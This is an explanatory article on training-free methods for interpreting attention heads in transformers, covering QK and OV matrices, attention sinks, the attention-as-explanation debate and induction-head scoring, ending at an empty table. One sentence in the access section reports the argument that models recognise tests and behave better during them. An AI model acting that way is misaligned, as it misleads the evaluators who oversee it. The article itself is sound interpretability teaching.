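# Interpreting attention heads in pretrained transformers without training or architectural change

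## What an attention head does and which methods train nothing

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads move information between token positions. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel.

Training sets an attention head's weights, and researchers then try to find out what the head does. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Researchers have identified many heads with recognisable jobs. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, a survey by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), lists heads that attend to the preceding token, pick out rare words, copy a name to the end of a sentence where the model has to predict it,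 or step from one ordinal number to the next. The best known is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. For example, if a surname followed a first name earlier in the text, the head makes that surname more likely when the first name appears again.

Some methods for studying an attention head train a second model on its activity. Others use only the pretrained model, unchanged: an analyst can look at where the head attends, multiply its weight matrices together, project its output onto the vocabulary, or remove that output during a run and see what the model does worse.

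### From tokens to logits

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At any later depth, the vector at each position is the original token vector plus the output of every component so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. A layer usually contains a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Both read from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and write to it by adding their output.

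After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding, a matrix with one direction for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called its logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

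The residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so each logit is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the original token. The separate terms show how much each head contributed to the model's preference for one token over another.

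### One head as a formula

At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The head scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of the current query with that position's key. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which set how much the current position draws on each earlier one. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights, and an output matrix maps the average back to the full width of the stream.

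Let x_i be the residual stream at position i, written as a row, and let d_h be the length of the query and key vectors. For the current position i and the positions j up to and including it:

score(i, j) = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d_h

A(i, j) = softmax of score(i, j), taken over all j ≤ i

output(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) x_j W_V W_O

The table of all the weights A(i, j) on one input is the head's attention pattern. The head's four weight matrices occur only in two products. The QK matrix, W_Q W_Kᵀ, determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix, W_V W_O, determines what it writes when it attends there. (Elhage and colleagues write the OV matrix as W_O W_V because they use column vectors where Ferrando and colleagues use row vectors.) Both products are as wide and as tall as the residual stream, but the head's inner vectors are often only 64 or 128 numbers long, so it can read from and write to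 only a small part of the stream.

The main observation of Elhage and colleagues is that a head's choice of source position is separable from the information it moves. They imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In the simplified, attention-only models they studied, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity comes from the patterns.

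The split also limits what a head can do. Suppose a head in a one-layer model attends back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The OV matrix receives only "keep", not the preposition the model has just read, so the head must also raise "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models and could predict them from the algebra.

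Heads in the same layer do not depend on one another. Standard descriptions obscure this because they concatenate the heads' results and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and show that the layer's output equals the sum of the heads' separate outputs. In their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) say this modular structure is why analysts can disable one head while the others keep working.

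Real models complicate the formula in three ways. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each block; if the analyst treats the scaling factor as a constant, the operation becomes linear and can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Rotary position encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the score reflects the distance between two tokens and there is a different QK matrix for each distance. The OV matrix is the same at every distance, which *RoVE* (2026) proposes to address by rotating the values too. Grouped-query attention, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) covers alongside ordinary attention, lets several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head keeps its own queries and output matrix, so the heads can still attend to different places and write different things.

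### A toy head worked by hand

In an example prompt of three tokens, a head at the last position has attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 for them. Raising *e* to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives the attention weights. To find how much each token would add to a possible answer's logit if it received all the attention, the analyst passes the token's vector through the OV matrix and takes the dot product of the result with the answer's unembedding direction. In this example, the dot products are 0, 4 and 1.

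| Token | Score | Attention weight | Value along the answer direction | Contribution to the answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Second | 1 | 0.24 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Third | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

The head adds about 1.07 to the answer's logit. It gives two thirds of its attention to the first token, which contributes nothing, and a quarter to another token, which produces more than nine tenths of the effect. Someone who looked only at the attention pattern would name the wrong source. Ferrando and colleagues warn more generally that attention weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply.

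The first token also matters, even though it supplies no content in favour of the answer. If the analyst blocks the head from attending to it, softmax splits the attention between the other two tokens, at 0.73 and 0.27, and the head's contribution rises to about 3.19. The first token's presence therefore cuts the head's effect by two thirds. How much a token contributes depends on whether the attention pattern is held fixed or allowed to change.

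### Four questions in one

"What does this head compute?" bundles several questions that need different evidence:

- Where does the head read, and why there?
- What does it write?
- What difference does that make to the model's output?
- On which inputs do the other answers hold?

The toy head's attention scores determine which positions it reads from, and those scores depend on what earlier layers put into the queries and keys. The last two columns of the table describe what the head writes, but only along one direction. The same output might also lower a rival answer's logit, or carry information that affects no token's logit directly and is useful only to a later head.

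The arithmetic cannot show how much the head affects the model's answer. An extra 1.07 may decide the answer, or it may make no difference if other components have already built up a lead of ten. Later layers may also amplify or cancel the head's output. Kadem and Zheng describe 2019 work by Michel and colleagues, which found that the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the ones a task depended on, and that some prominent heads could be removed with little loss.

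The question about inputs is the easiest to forget, because a study usually starts from one task. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, Anthropic's tool for browsing heads, to re-examine a head that earlier research had described as measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the head also linked the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, and the pieces of long words. The earlier description was correct for the inputs it was based on, but it left out most of what the head computes.

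### What counts as training-free

A training-free method fits no new model and does not change the studied model's weights or architecture. It may change activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes during a run, because these changes disappear when the run ends.

Surveys of the field divide the methods differently. Zheng and colleagues sort methods for discovering what heads do into "Modeling-Free" and "Modeling-Required". Modeling-Free methods alter an activation and observe the effect. An analyst can add or subtract a direction, replace a head's output with zero or an average (ablation), or replace it with the output from a run on another prompt (activation patching). Modeling-Required methods build an explicit model of the head, and the survey subdivides them by whether that model needs training. A probe needs training because it is a classifier that learns to predict some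 property from a head's activations. Scores designed by hand need no training, so the survey classifies them as "Modeling-Required, training-free".

One of these is the retrieval score, which Wu and colleagues devised to find heads that locate specific information in a long text. It is the share of test cases in which the head gives its highest attention to the token it should retrieve. Zheng and colleagues reasonably call such a formula a model, because it relates a property of the head to a behaviour of the system. But the formula has no parameters to fit, and a reader can check it line by line, so by the definition above it belongs with patching and ablation. Reading a weight matrix also belongs there, though it has no obvious place in the survey's Modeling-Free group, where every listed method changes an activation.

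A later survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to this boundary. It describes ranking components by the size of their weights or activations as "training-free but data-dependent", and says that projecting an activation onto the vocabulary needs no auxiliary training, whereas probing needs labelled data and a training run. Data dependence matters for heads in particular because, although a weight matrix is the same for every input, an attention pattern, a score or a patching result comes from particular texts and may not carry over to others.

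Several common practices sit near the boundary:

- **Averages.** One form of ablation replaces a head's output with its mean over a dataset. The mean comes from data, but it is a summary statistic that nobody optimised, so the method stays training-free. The choice of dataset can still change the result.
- **Principal component analysis.** This finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Luger and colleagues use it to see whether a head's activations fall into separate clusters, and they treat the picture as a source of hypotheses. One could call the directions a fitted model. They come from a fixed calculation without labels or a training run, and counting them as training-free is a matter of convention.
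- **Gradients.** Training uses gradients, but an analyst can compute how a logit would respond to a small change in a head's output and stop there. The weights stay as they were. Zhang and colleagues note the extra computation this takes.
- **Descriptions by a language model.** An analyst may show a head's strongest examples to a language model and ask what they have in common. Somebody trained that model, but not for this purpose, and the analysis fits nothing new. Its answer is a guess that needs testing like anyone else's.
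- **Probes and learned masks.** A probe falls outside the definition, however small it is, because its parameters come from optimisation. So does the pruning method of Voita and colleagues, which Kadem and Zheng describe beside ordinary ablation: it learns a switch for each head during training, where ordinary ablation turns heads off by hand.

A single tool can include both training-free and trained methods. HeadVis shows attention patterns and simple scores for every head, which require no training. It also breaks a head's attention down into interpretable features, using a large, separately trained dictionary related to the sparse autoencoder.

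### Who can apply these methods

These methods all require access to the model's internals. Reading a QK or OV matrix requires the weights, reading attention patterns requires the activations from a run, and patching requires a way to overwrite those activations. A chat window or an ordinary API that returns only text provides none of these.

Anyone with suitable hardware can do this work on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and a first look may not even require the hardware. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced that the interpretability platform Neuronpedia had put more than 36,000 heads from 37 models online for anyone to browse. Their example, the small model Qwen 3.5 0.8B, has 24 layers of 8 heads by their count, or 192 in all, which is already more than anyone would want to study by eye.

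A developer's own staff are best placed to analyze a closed model. The case studies by Luger and colleagues concern Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed Anthropic model, and outsiders can inspect only the subset of its heads that the company chose to publish. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access means sending queries and observing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as hidden activations or token probabilities. White-box access is full access, including activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. They report that companies often restrict external evaluators to black-box access, which rules out every method described here.

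An evaluator does not always need a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let outsiders run some grey-box and white-box analyses while the parameters stay with the company. Such interfaces would work well for attention patterns and patching. Weight analysis is harder to do this way because it studies the parameters themselves, though a developer could run an outsider's code and return only the results.

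Pressure for deeper access to models has grown during 2026. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need intermediate activations because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Apollo adds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists activations, gradients and logits, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a company's in-house evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief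 executive had pledged. Such access could let outsiders study attention heads in closed models if it includes permission to run experiments on activations, as well as to see documents and talk to staff.

### The order of work

An analyst with the necessary access should usually start with attention patterns, because a single run of the model gives the pattern of every head. Patterns over many texts suggest a rule, such as "this head attends to the previous token", which the analyst can then test on texts written for that purpose. If the rule holds up in these tests, the analyst can trace the attention scores back to the parts of the query and key that produce them, and to the earlier components that those parts come from.

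The OV matrix then shows what the head can write, and the unembedding shows how much it adds to a particular answer on a particular prompt. Removing or swapping the head's output comes later, partly because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the computation required grows in proportion to the number of components tested. A drop in performance is also hard to interpret without some prior idea of what the head was supplying. With these results, the analyst can judge whether the evidence supports the claim about the head and whether a trained tool would add enough to justify training one.

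## Reading where a head attends

An attention pattern records the exact weights a head used on one text. Mistakes arise when an analyst generalizes from patterns in a few passages, or assumes that a token with a large weight influenced the model's answer.

### Choosing texts and recording patterns

The analyst first runs the model on a sample of ordinary text and stores each head's attention pattern for every passage. The passages with the largest weights are the natural place to start, but they show only the head's most extreme behaviour. Passages drawn at random from those with high, medium and low weights show how the head behaves the rest of the time.

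The analyst then compares any apparent rule with a simple positional one. For example, a head that attends from nouns to their adjectives may only be attending to the previous token, since English adjectives usually come just before their nouns. The weight expected by chance also depends on position. The second token of a text can attend only to itself and the first token, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each a weight of 0.5. At the thousandth token, the same head would give each token 0.001, so a weight of 0.5 there would be far above chance.

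In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention of all 144 heads in the base version of BERT on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. BERT is an early transformer that learns by filling in blanked-out words, so its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Four heads put, on average, more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next token. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no word usually received more than a tenth of it.

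They then tested the heads on newspaper sentences with labelled grammatical relations. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of the related word. The baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
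| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Particle and its verb ("give up") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The particle head has the highest accuracy in the table, but always guessing the preceding word is right 91.4% of the time. The head for noun modifiers does no better than a rule that picks the next word. Clark and colleagues also chose the best of 144 heads for each relation, so a small lead over the baseline may only reflect that selection. Neither position nor selection is likely to explain the leads for determiners and direct objects, which are over 40 points. Another head picked a correct earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a simple word-matching rule and 69% for a more elaborate rule-based system.

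### Browsing heads across a dataset

Clark and colleagues knew which relations they were looking for. HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, lets an analyst start without a hypothesis. It opens on a scatter plot of all the model's heads, and the analyst chooses what to plot on each axis, such as a head's layer or how strongly it behaves like an induction head. Luger and colleagues recommend starting with heads at the extremes, because these often do something recognisable.

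Choosing a head brings up passages grouped by their highest attention weight. Colours mark the tokens that attend most strongly, and hovering over a token shows where its attention goes. Another view lists the tokens that attend, or receive attention, most strongly on average. Unlike the open-source release, Anthropic's internal version also accepts sentences the analyst types in and can rank all heads by how much they attend between two chosen tokens.

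Only attribution needs the trained dictionary, which is a weakly causal crosscoder with ten million features. Attribution splits an attention score or a head's output into contributions from features. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, and they needed the dictionary more for some heads than for others.

Luger and colleagues needed attribution least for the line-width head, because its behaviours on line widths, years and long words were all visible in the attention patterns, and principal component analysis separated them into clusters. But when they tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, even though the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit remainder. Neither browsing nor the attributions had revealed this limit.

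Another head seemed to perform induction on rhymes. In one poem it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. The attention pattern shows where the head attended, but not why. The trained features suggested that it was matching an "ee" sound at the end of a line.

The dictionary was most useful for a head that earlier research had found to select answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question, its attention patterns gave only a vague impression of what it does, and principal component analysis produced a single cloud of points. Attributions suggested that the head finds content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. Luger and colleagues think this may be one general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced and cannot yet describe it precisely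 enough to test.

The last head's attention between places and people was puzzling at first. In a sentence typed in as a test, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid. This suggested that the head attends to the item that does not belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. This is strong evidence that the head follows the rule on sentences of that form, and they obtained it without trained features. However, many of the head's examples in ordinary text did not fit the rule.

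Attention patterns can be hard to read because attention connects positions, and by the middle layers the vector at a position may hold much more than the word itself. In one of the puzzling examples, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The passage described a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

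Luger and colleagues looked at one pair of tokens at a time, which they point out hides any rule that depends on competition between tokens. For example, a head might attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind only when the first is absent. An analyst could look for such a rule by deleting the preferred token and checking where the attention goes.

### Examples from a single dataset

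A head's strongest examples can suggest a clear rule that holds only for the texts in the sample. The best demonstration concerns neurons rather than heads. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and often began with a date. Those from novels fitted neither description.

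For each of 25 BERT neurons, Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated the ten sentences that activated it most strongly in each of four text collections. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, though each set of sentences would have looked convincing by itself. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in BERT's activation space, and 14% of those drawn at random. A shared theme among top examples is therefore poor evidence that a component represents that theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. They also found that each collection occupied its own region of the space.

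That study did not test attention heads, and a head's pattern differs in kind from a neuron's activation. But both methods sort examples by strength and read the top few, and the line-width and answer-selection heads both looked narrower on one task than on general text. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a hypothesis on several datasets, which for heads requires only a few more runs.

### Attention sinks and small value vectors

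Even with a good sample of texts, the largest weights often fall on tokens that carry no useful information. BERT's input includes a separator token after each of its two paragraphs. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to these separators. If attention were spread evenly over a 128-token passage, the two separators would get about 1/64 of it.

Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply. Softmax makes the attention weights add up to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. The head that links direct objects to their verbs fits this idea, because words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator in that head. Gradients also supported the idea, since slightly changing the attention to the separator from layer 5 onwards barely changed BERT's predictions.

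In models that generate text from left to right, the first token usually plays this role, and researchers call it an attention sink. *BOS Summary* (2026) traces the term to work on streaming language models, which process very long inputs. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first position suits the role because every later token can attend to it, while its own vector is unaffected by later text because it can attend only to itself.

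A sink can receive most of a head's attention weight and still add little, because the value vector at that position is short. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains this with the triangle inequality, which implies that a head's output cannot be longer than the weighted sum of the lengths of its value vectors. If nearly all the weight falls on a very short vector, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

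Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a correction that takes this length into account. Instead of the weight A(i, j), the analyst reports the length of the vector that position j contributes:

‖A(i, j) x_j W_V W_O‖

When Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, using Wikipedia data from Clark and colleagues, separators, commas and full stops were largely no longer prominent. For separators, the attention weight and the length of the transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so those with the largest weights tended to have the shortest vectors. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, but not noticeably less attention. An ordinary attention map shows only the weights, so it does not show that BERT discounts these tokens by shortening their vectors.

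Lengths still leave out direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite ways cancel, and a measure based on length would count both as large contributions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how much of a head's output each position accounts for along the output's own direction. If v_j is the transformed vector x_j W_V W_O and o_i is the head's output, the contribution of position j is

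c(i, j) = A(i, j) × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(v_j, o_i)

The contribution weights add up to one, and a negative weight means that the position reduces the output. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the first token, which is the sink, and 0.2 on a content token, and that their vectors lie along one line with values of −0.5 and 4. The weighted values are −0.4 and 0.8, so the output is 0.4. The norm-based measure gives 0.4 and 0.8, which doesn't show that the two vectors point in opposite directions, whereas the contribution weights are −1 and 2. The sink takes most of the attention weight, which cuts the content token's effect from 4 to 0.8, and its own vector then cancels half of what is left.

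To compare the measures, Cunningham and Muça Cirone deleted tokens' value vectors in four language models of about seven or eight billion parameters and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Predictions worsened most when they deleted the tokens ranked highest by contribution weights, and least when they used raw attention weights. They did not delete sink tokens, because doing so would have distorted the comparison.

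Researchers disagree about whether sinks are passive. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information, while earlier accounts treat them as a place to put unused attention. Measurements in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) partly support both views. In five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families, the sink's value vector was typically between 0.05 and 0.30 times the usual length, and it pointed slightly against the vectors of other tokens, with median cosines of about −0.1 to −0.2. If a head puts four fifths of its weight on the sink, these figures imply that the sink's vector cancels little of the other tokens' contribution compared with how much that contribution shrinks from losing the weight. The cancellation matters more as the sink's share approaches one. *On the Nature of Attention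 Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) adds that, because most tokens attend strongly to the sink, even a short value vector acts as a shared bias on nearly every position.

An analyst can reasonably hide the first token's column when displaying a pattern so that the smaller weights are visible, but should keep the column in the calculations, as the toy head's first token showed.

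### The dispute over attention as explanation

These corrections describe what a position contributes to a head, but many early users of attention maps wanted to explain a model's decision by pointing to the words it attended to. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights do not explain decisions in this way. None of their models was a transformer. Most were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a running memory, followed by a single attention layer that averaged the results just before the decision.

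Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of deleting it. For a classifier of film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately. They suspected that the recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words, so the vector at one word's position no longer stands for that word. The same problem occurs in transformers, as with the "a" that held information about Zambia.

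Jain and Wallace next changed the attention weights. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the prediction. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was effectively the same. They argued that if both sets of weights lead to the same decision, we can't take either as showing the reason for it. There were exceptions, such as medical records that indicated diabetes. A few words in these records determined the prediction, and moving attention away from them changed it.

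Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and chosen new ones freely for each text. Film reviews averaged 179 tokens, and the search had to preserve only one number, so its success was unsurprising. The search did not show that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also denied that an explanation must be unique.

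They ran four experiments of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models with attention fixed to be uniform. On a news-sorting task, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.960, against 0.964 with ordinary attention. A task that does not need attention cannot show whether attention explains anything, so they dropped it.
- **Different random seeds.** They retrained the same model from eight starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. For some kinds of text it varied a good deal, which made the alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less striking.
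- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending elsewhere. This worked on all four remaining datasets, but the differences in attention were less extreme than those that Jain and Wallace had found.
- **Borrowed weights.** They gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversary's. The original weights had captured something useful about the words. On one of the medical datasets, however, the adversary's weights worked equally well.

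The trained adversary supports Jain and Wallace's central point that a working model can reach the same predictions with quite different attention. Trained attention is still usually far from arbitrary, as the results with borrowed weights show, and this supports Wiegreffe and Pinter. The remaining disagreement is largely about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its decision. The adversary may also be hard to train on other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

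A head's attention pattern correctly records where the head read, but it does not establish that the tokens there decided the output. That inference is weaker in a transformer than in the models of 2019, because a head is one of hundreds and many layers may follow it. Kadem and Zheng credit the debate with moving researchers from looking at heads to removing them.

### When different weights give the same output

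Jain and Wallace allowed a small change in the prediction, but Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that a transformer's attention weights can often change with no effect. For example, if two tokens have identical value vectors, moving attention from one to the other doesn't change the head's output. The weights can also change without effect whenever the value vectors are linearly dependent, meaning that some are combinations of the others.

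When a text has more tokens (n) than a head's value vectors have dimensions (d_v), the value vectors must be linearly dependent. The attention weights can then change in at least n − d_v independent directions without changing the head's output. Requiring the weights to sum to one removes at most one of these directions. Softmax weights are always positive, and they stay positive if the change is small enough. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so at least 63 directions remain for a 128-token passage and at least 935 for a 1,000-token text.

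Brunner and colleagues compute "effective attention", the part of the weights that affects the output, by subtracting the part that cancels out. In BERT, this subtraction removed the peak on separator tokens in the middle layers. Effective attention also matched the raw weights less closely as passages got longer. However, it can be negative, so its values can't be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, efficient attention, that keeps the weights as a probability distribution.

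The proof treats the weights as free to take any value, but in a real head they are computed from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) accounts for this step and finds that the size of the key vectors also matters. Some of the alternative weights may be impossible for the head to produce. The proof doesn't cast doubt on the recorded pattern, because an analyst reads the weights directly rather than inferring them from the output. But it does rule out the assumption that every difference between two attention maps is a difference in what the head does.

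### A task where the pattern need not show the algorithm

Brunner and colleagues studied one head on one text. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how much attention patterns can vary between whole models that solve the same task. They call a method "myopic" if it examines one component at a time. Their task uses Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to identify the most recent unclosed opening bracket.

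A programmer would solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when its partner arrives. The corresponding attention pattern would focus on the last unclosed bracket, and earlier researchers had seen such patterns in trained models. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer does not need them. They considered two-layer models in which the first layer supplies only each bracket's type and nesting depth. For such a model to predict optimally at every length, the second layer has to satisfy what they call the balance condition:

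(e_open − e_close)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (c₁ − c₂) = 0

Here e_open and e_close are the first layer's output vectors for a matching pair of brackets, written as columns, and c₁ and c₂ are its output vectors for any two closing brackets that could be the current token. The condition requires the difference between the attention scores of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket to be the same whichever closing bracket is the current token.

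This is because a closed pair should not influence what comes next. Its two brackets have to contribute vectors that cancel, and they can do so for every current token only if the ratio between their attention weights stays fixed. Wen and colleagues prove this by considering a text into which the same matched pair is inserted repeatedly. If each pair left even a small remainder, the remainders would build up until they swamped everything else, and the model could no longer identify which bracket was still open. Their proof that the condition is necessary assumes that no bracket's value vector vanishes after normalisation. They also show that the condition is sufficient for a particular construction with a large enough feed-forward network.

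Uniform attention passes the test because equal scores make every gap zero. The value vectors can then match the brackets, which one might have expected the attention pattern to do. Each opening bracket can contribute a vector for its type and depth, and its partner can contribute the exact opposite. After "( [ ]", the two square brackets cancel and only the round bracket's vector remains, so the feed-forward network can predict that a round bracket has to close next. This model's attention map is uniform, and it would look the same for any other task. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed in this way, and the models fitted the task with more than 99% accuracy.

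Wen and colleagues proved that a sufficiently large random transformer, with four times as many layers as a target model, very probably contains a close approximation of that target, which can be obtained by setting the right weights to zero. Many of the layers are spare and only pass their input along, so for any single weight matrix in the large network, there are two ways of pruning the network that agree on that matrix but approximate entirely different models. A single matrix is therefore not enough to determine what the whole network does. However, the theorem is about networks pruned from random weights, and ordinary training may rarely produce different models that share a matrix.

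Evidence about attention patterns also comes from ordinary training. Wen and colleagues trained small models with two layers and one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. All of the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns usually did not resemble a stack and varied with the random starting point. On one test sequence, the average squared difference between two models' patterns was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. Constraining the first layer to supply only type and depth, in one particular encoding, reduced the difference to 0.24. The variation therefore depends heavily on how much freedom the architecture allows.

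Attention patterns that look meaningful can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model that copied its input with over 96% accuracy. Some of its heads attended neatly to closing brackets, which has nothing to do with copying. The residual stream can carry each token straight to the output, so the model could solve the task without those heads.

Wen and colleagues say that interpretable patterns can still emerge, though perhaps infrequently, and that their results do not conflict with detailed reverse-engineering of a particular model. Their models were tiny and had one head per layer, whereas many heads in language models have patterns that beat positional baselines and persist on sentences written to test them. The theorems also do not apply to an analyst who combines several kinds of evidence. In the model with uniform attention, the attention pattern alone does not reveal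 the algorithm, but the value vectors do, because each closing bracket's vector is the exact opposite of its partner's.

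## Testing a head against a stated rule

To test a rule that attention patterns suggest, the analyst states it precisely enough to predict which positions the head should attend to in any text, then measures how much attention those positions receive. The analyst compares this with the attention they would receive from a head that does not follow the rule.

### Induction heads

The best-known test of this kind is for induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties, prefix matching and copying. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. In copying, the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

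Ordinary text is a poor test of whether a head is an induction head. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" more than once, so an induction head at the next "Mrs" would attend to "Dursley". But so would a head that attends to any earlier word that would fit well after "Mrs", whether or not the two had appeared together. Olsson and colleagues therefore use a repeated list of random tokens. Random tokens don't naturally follow one another, so only the first copy of the list shows what comes next.

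The analyst also puts a start-of-sequence token in front of the list, which gives heads their usual attention sink. Olsson and colleagues report that without this token, some heads that match prefixes in real text get unusually low scores.

Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, give a simple formula for the prefix-matching score. Let the start token be at position 0, the first copy of N random tokens at positions 1 to N, and the second copy at positions N + 1 to 2N. For a token at position t in the second copy, the token that followed its first occurrence is at position t − N + 1. The score is the average attention to that position:

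PM = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ A(t, t − N + 1), summed over t from N + 1 to 2N − 1

The sum leaves out the last token because it first occurs at the end of the first copy. Fedorchenko and Alumäe use 50 random tokens and average over 40 sequences. Olsson and colleagues use 25 tokens that each occur four times and average over ten sequences.

In this example, the input is a start token followed by the list "lamp seven violet run" twice. The attention weights below are invented, and the last column shows the weight the same position would get from a head that spread its attention evenly.

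| Position | Current token | Position it should attend to | Attention weight | Even attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
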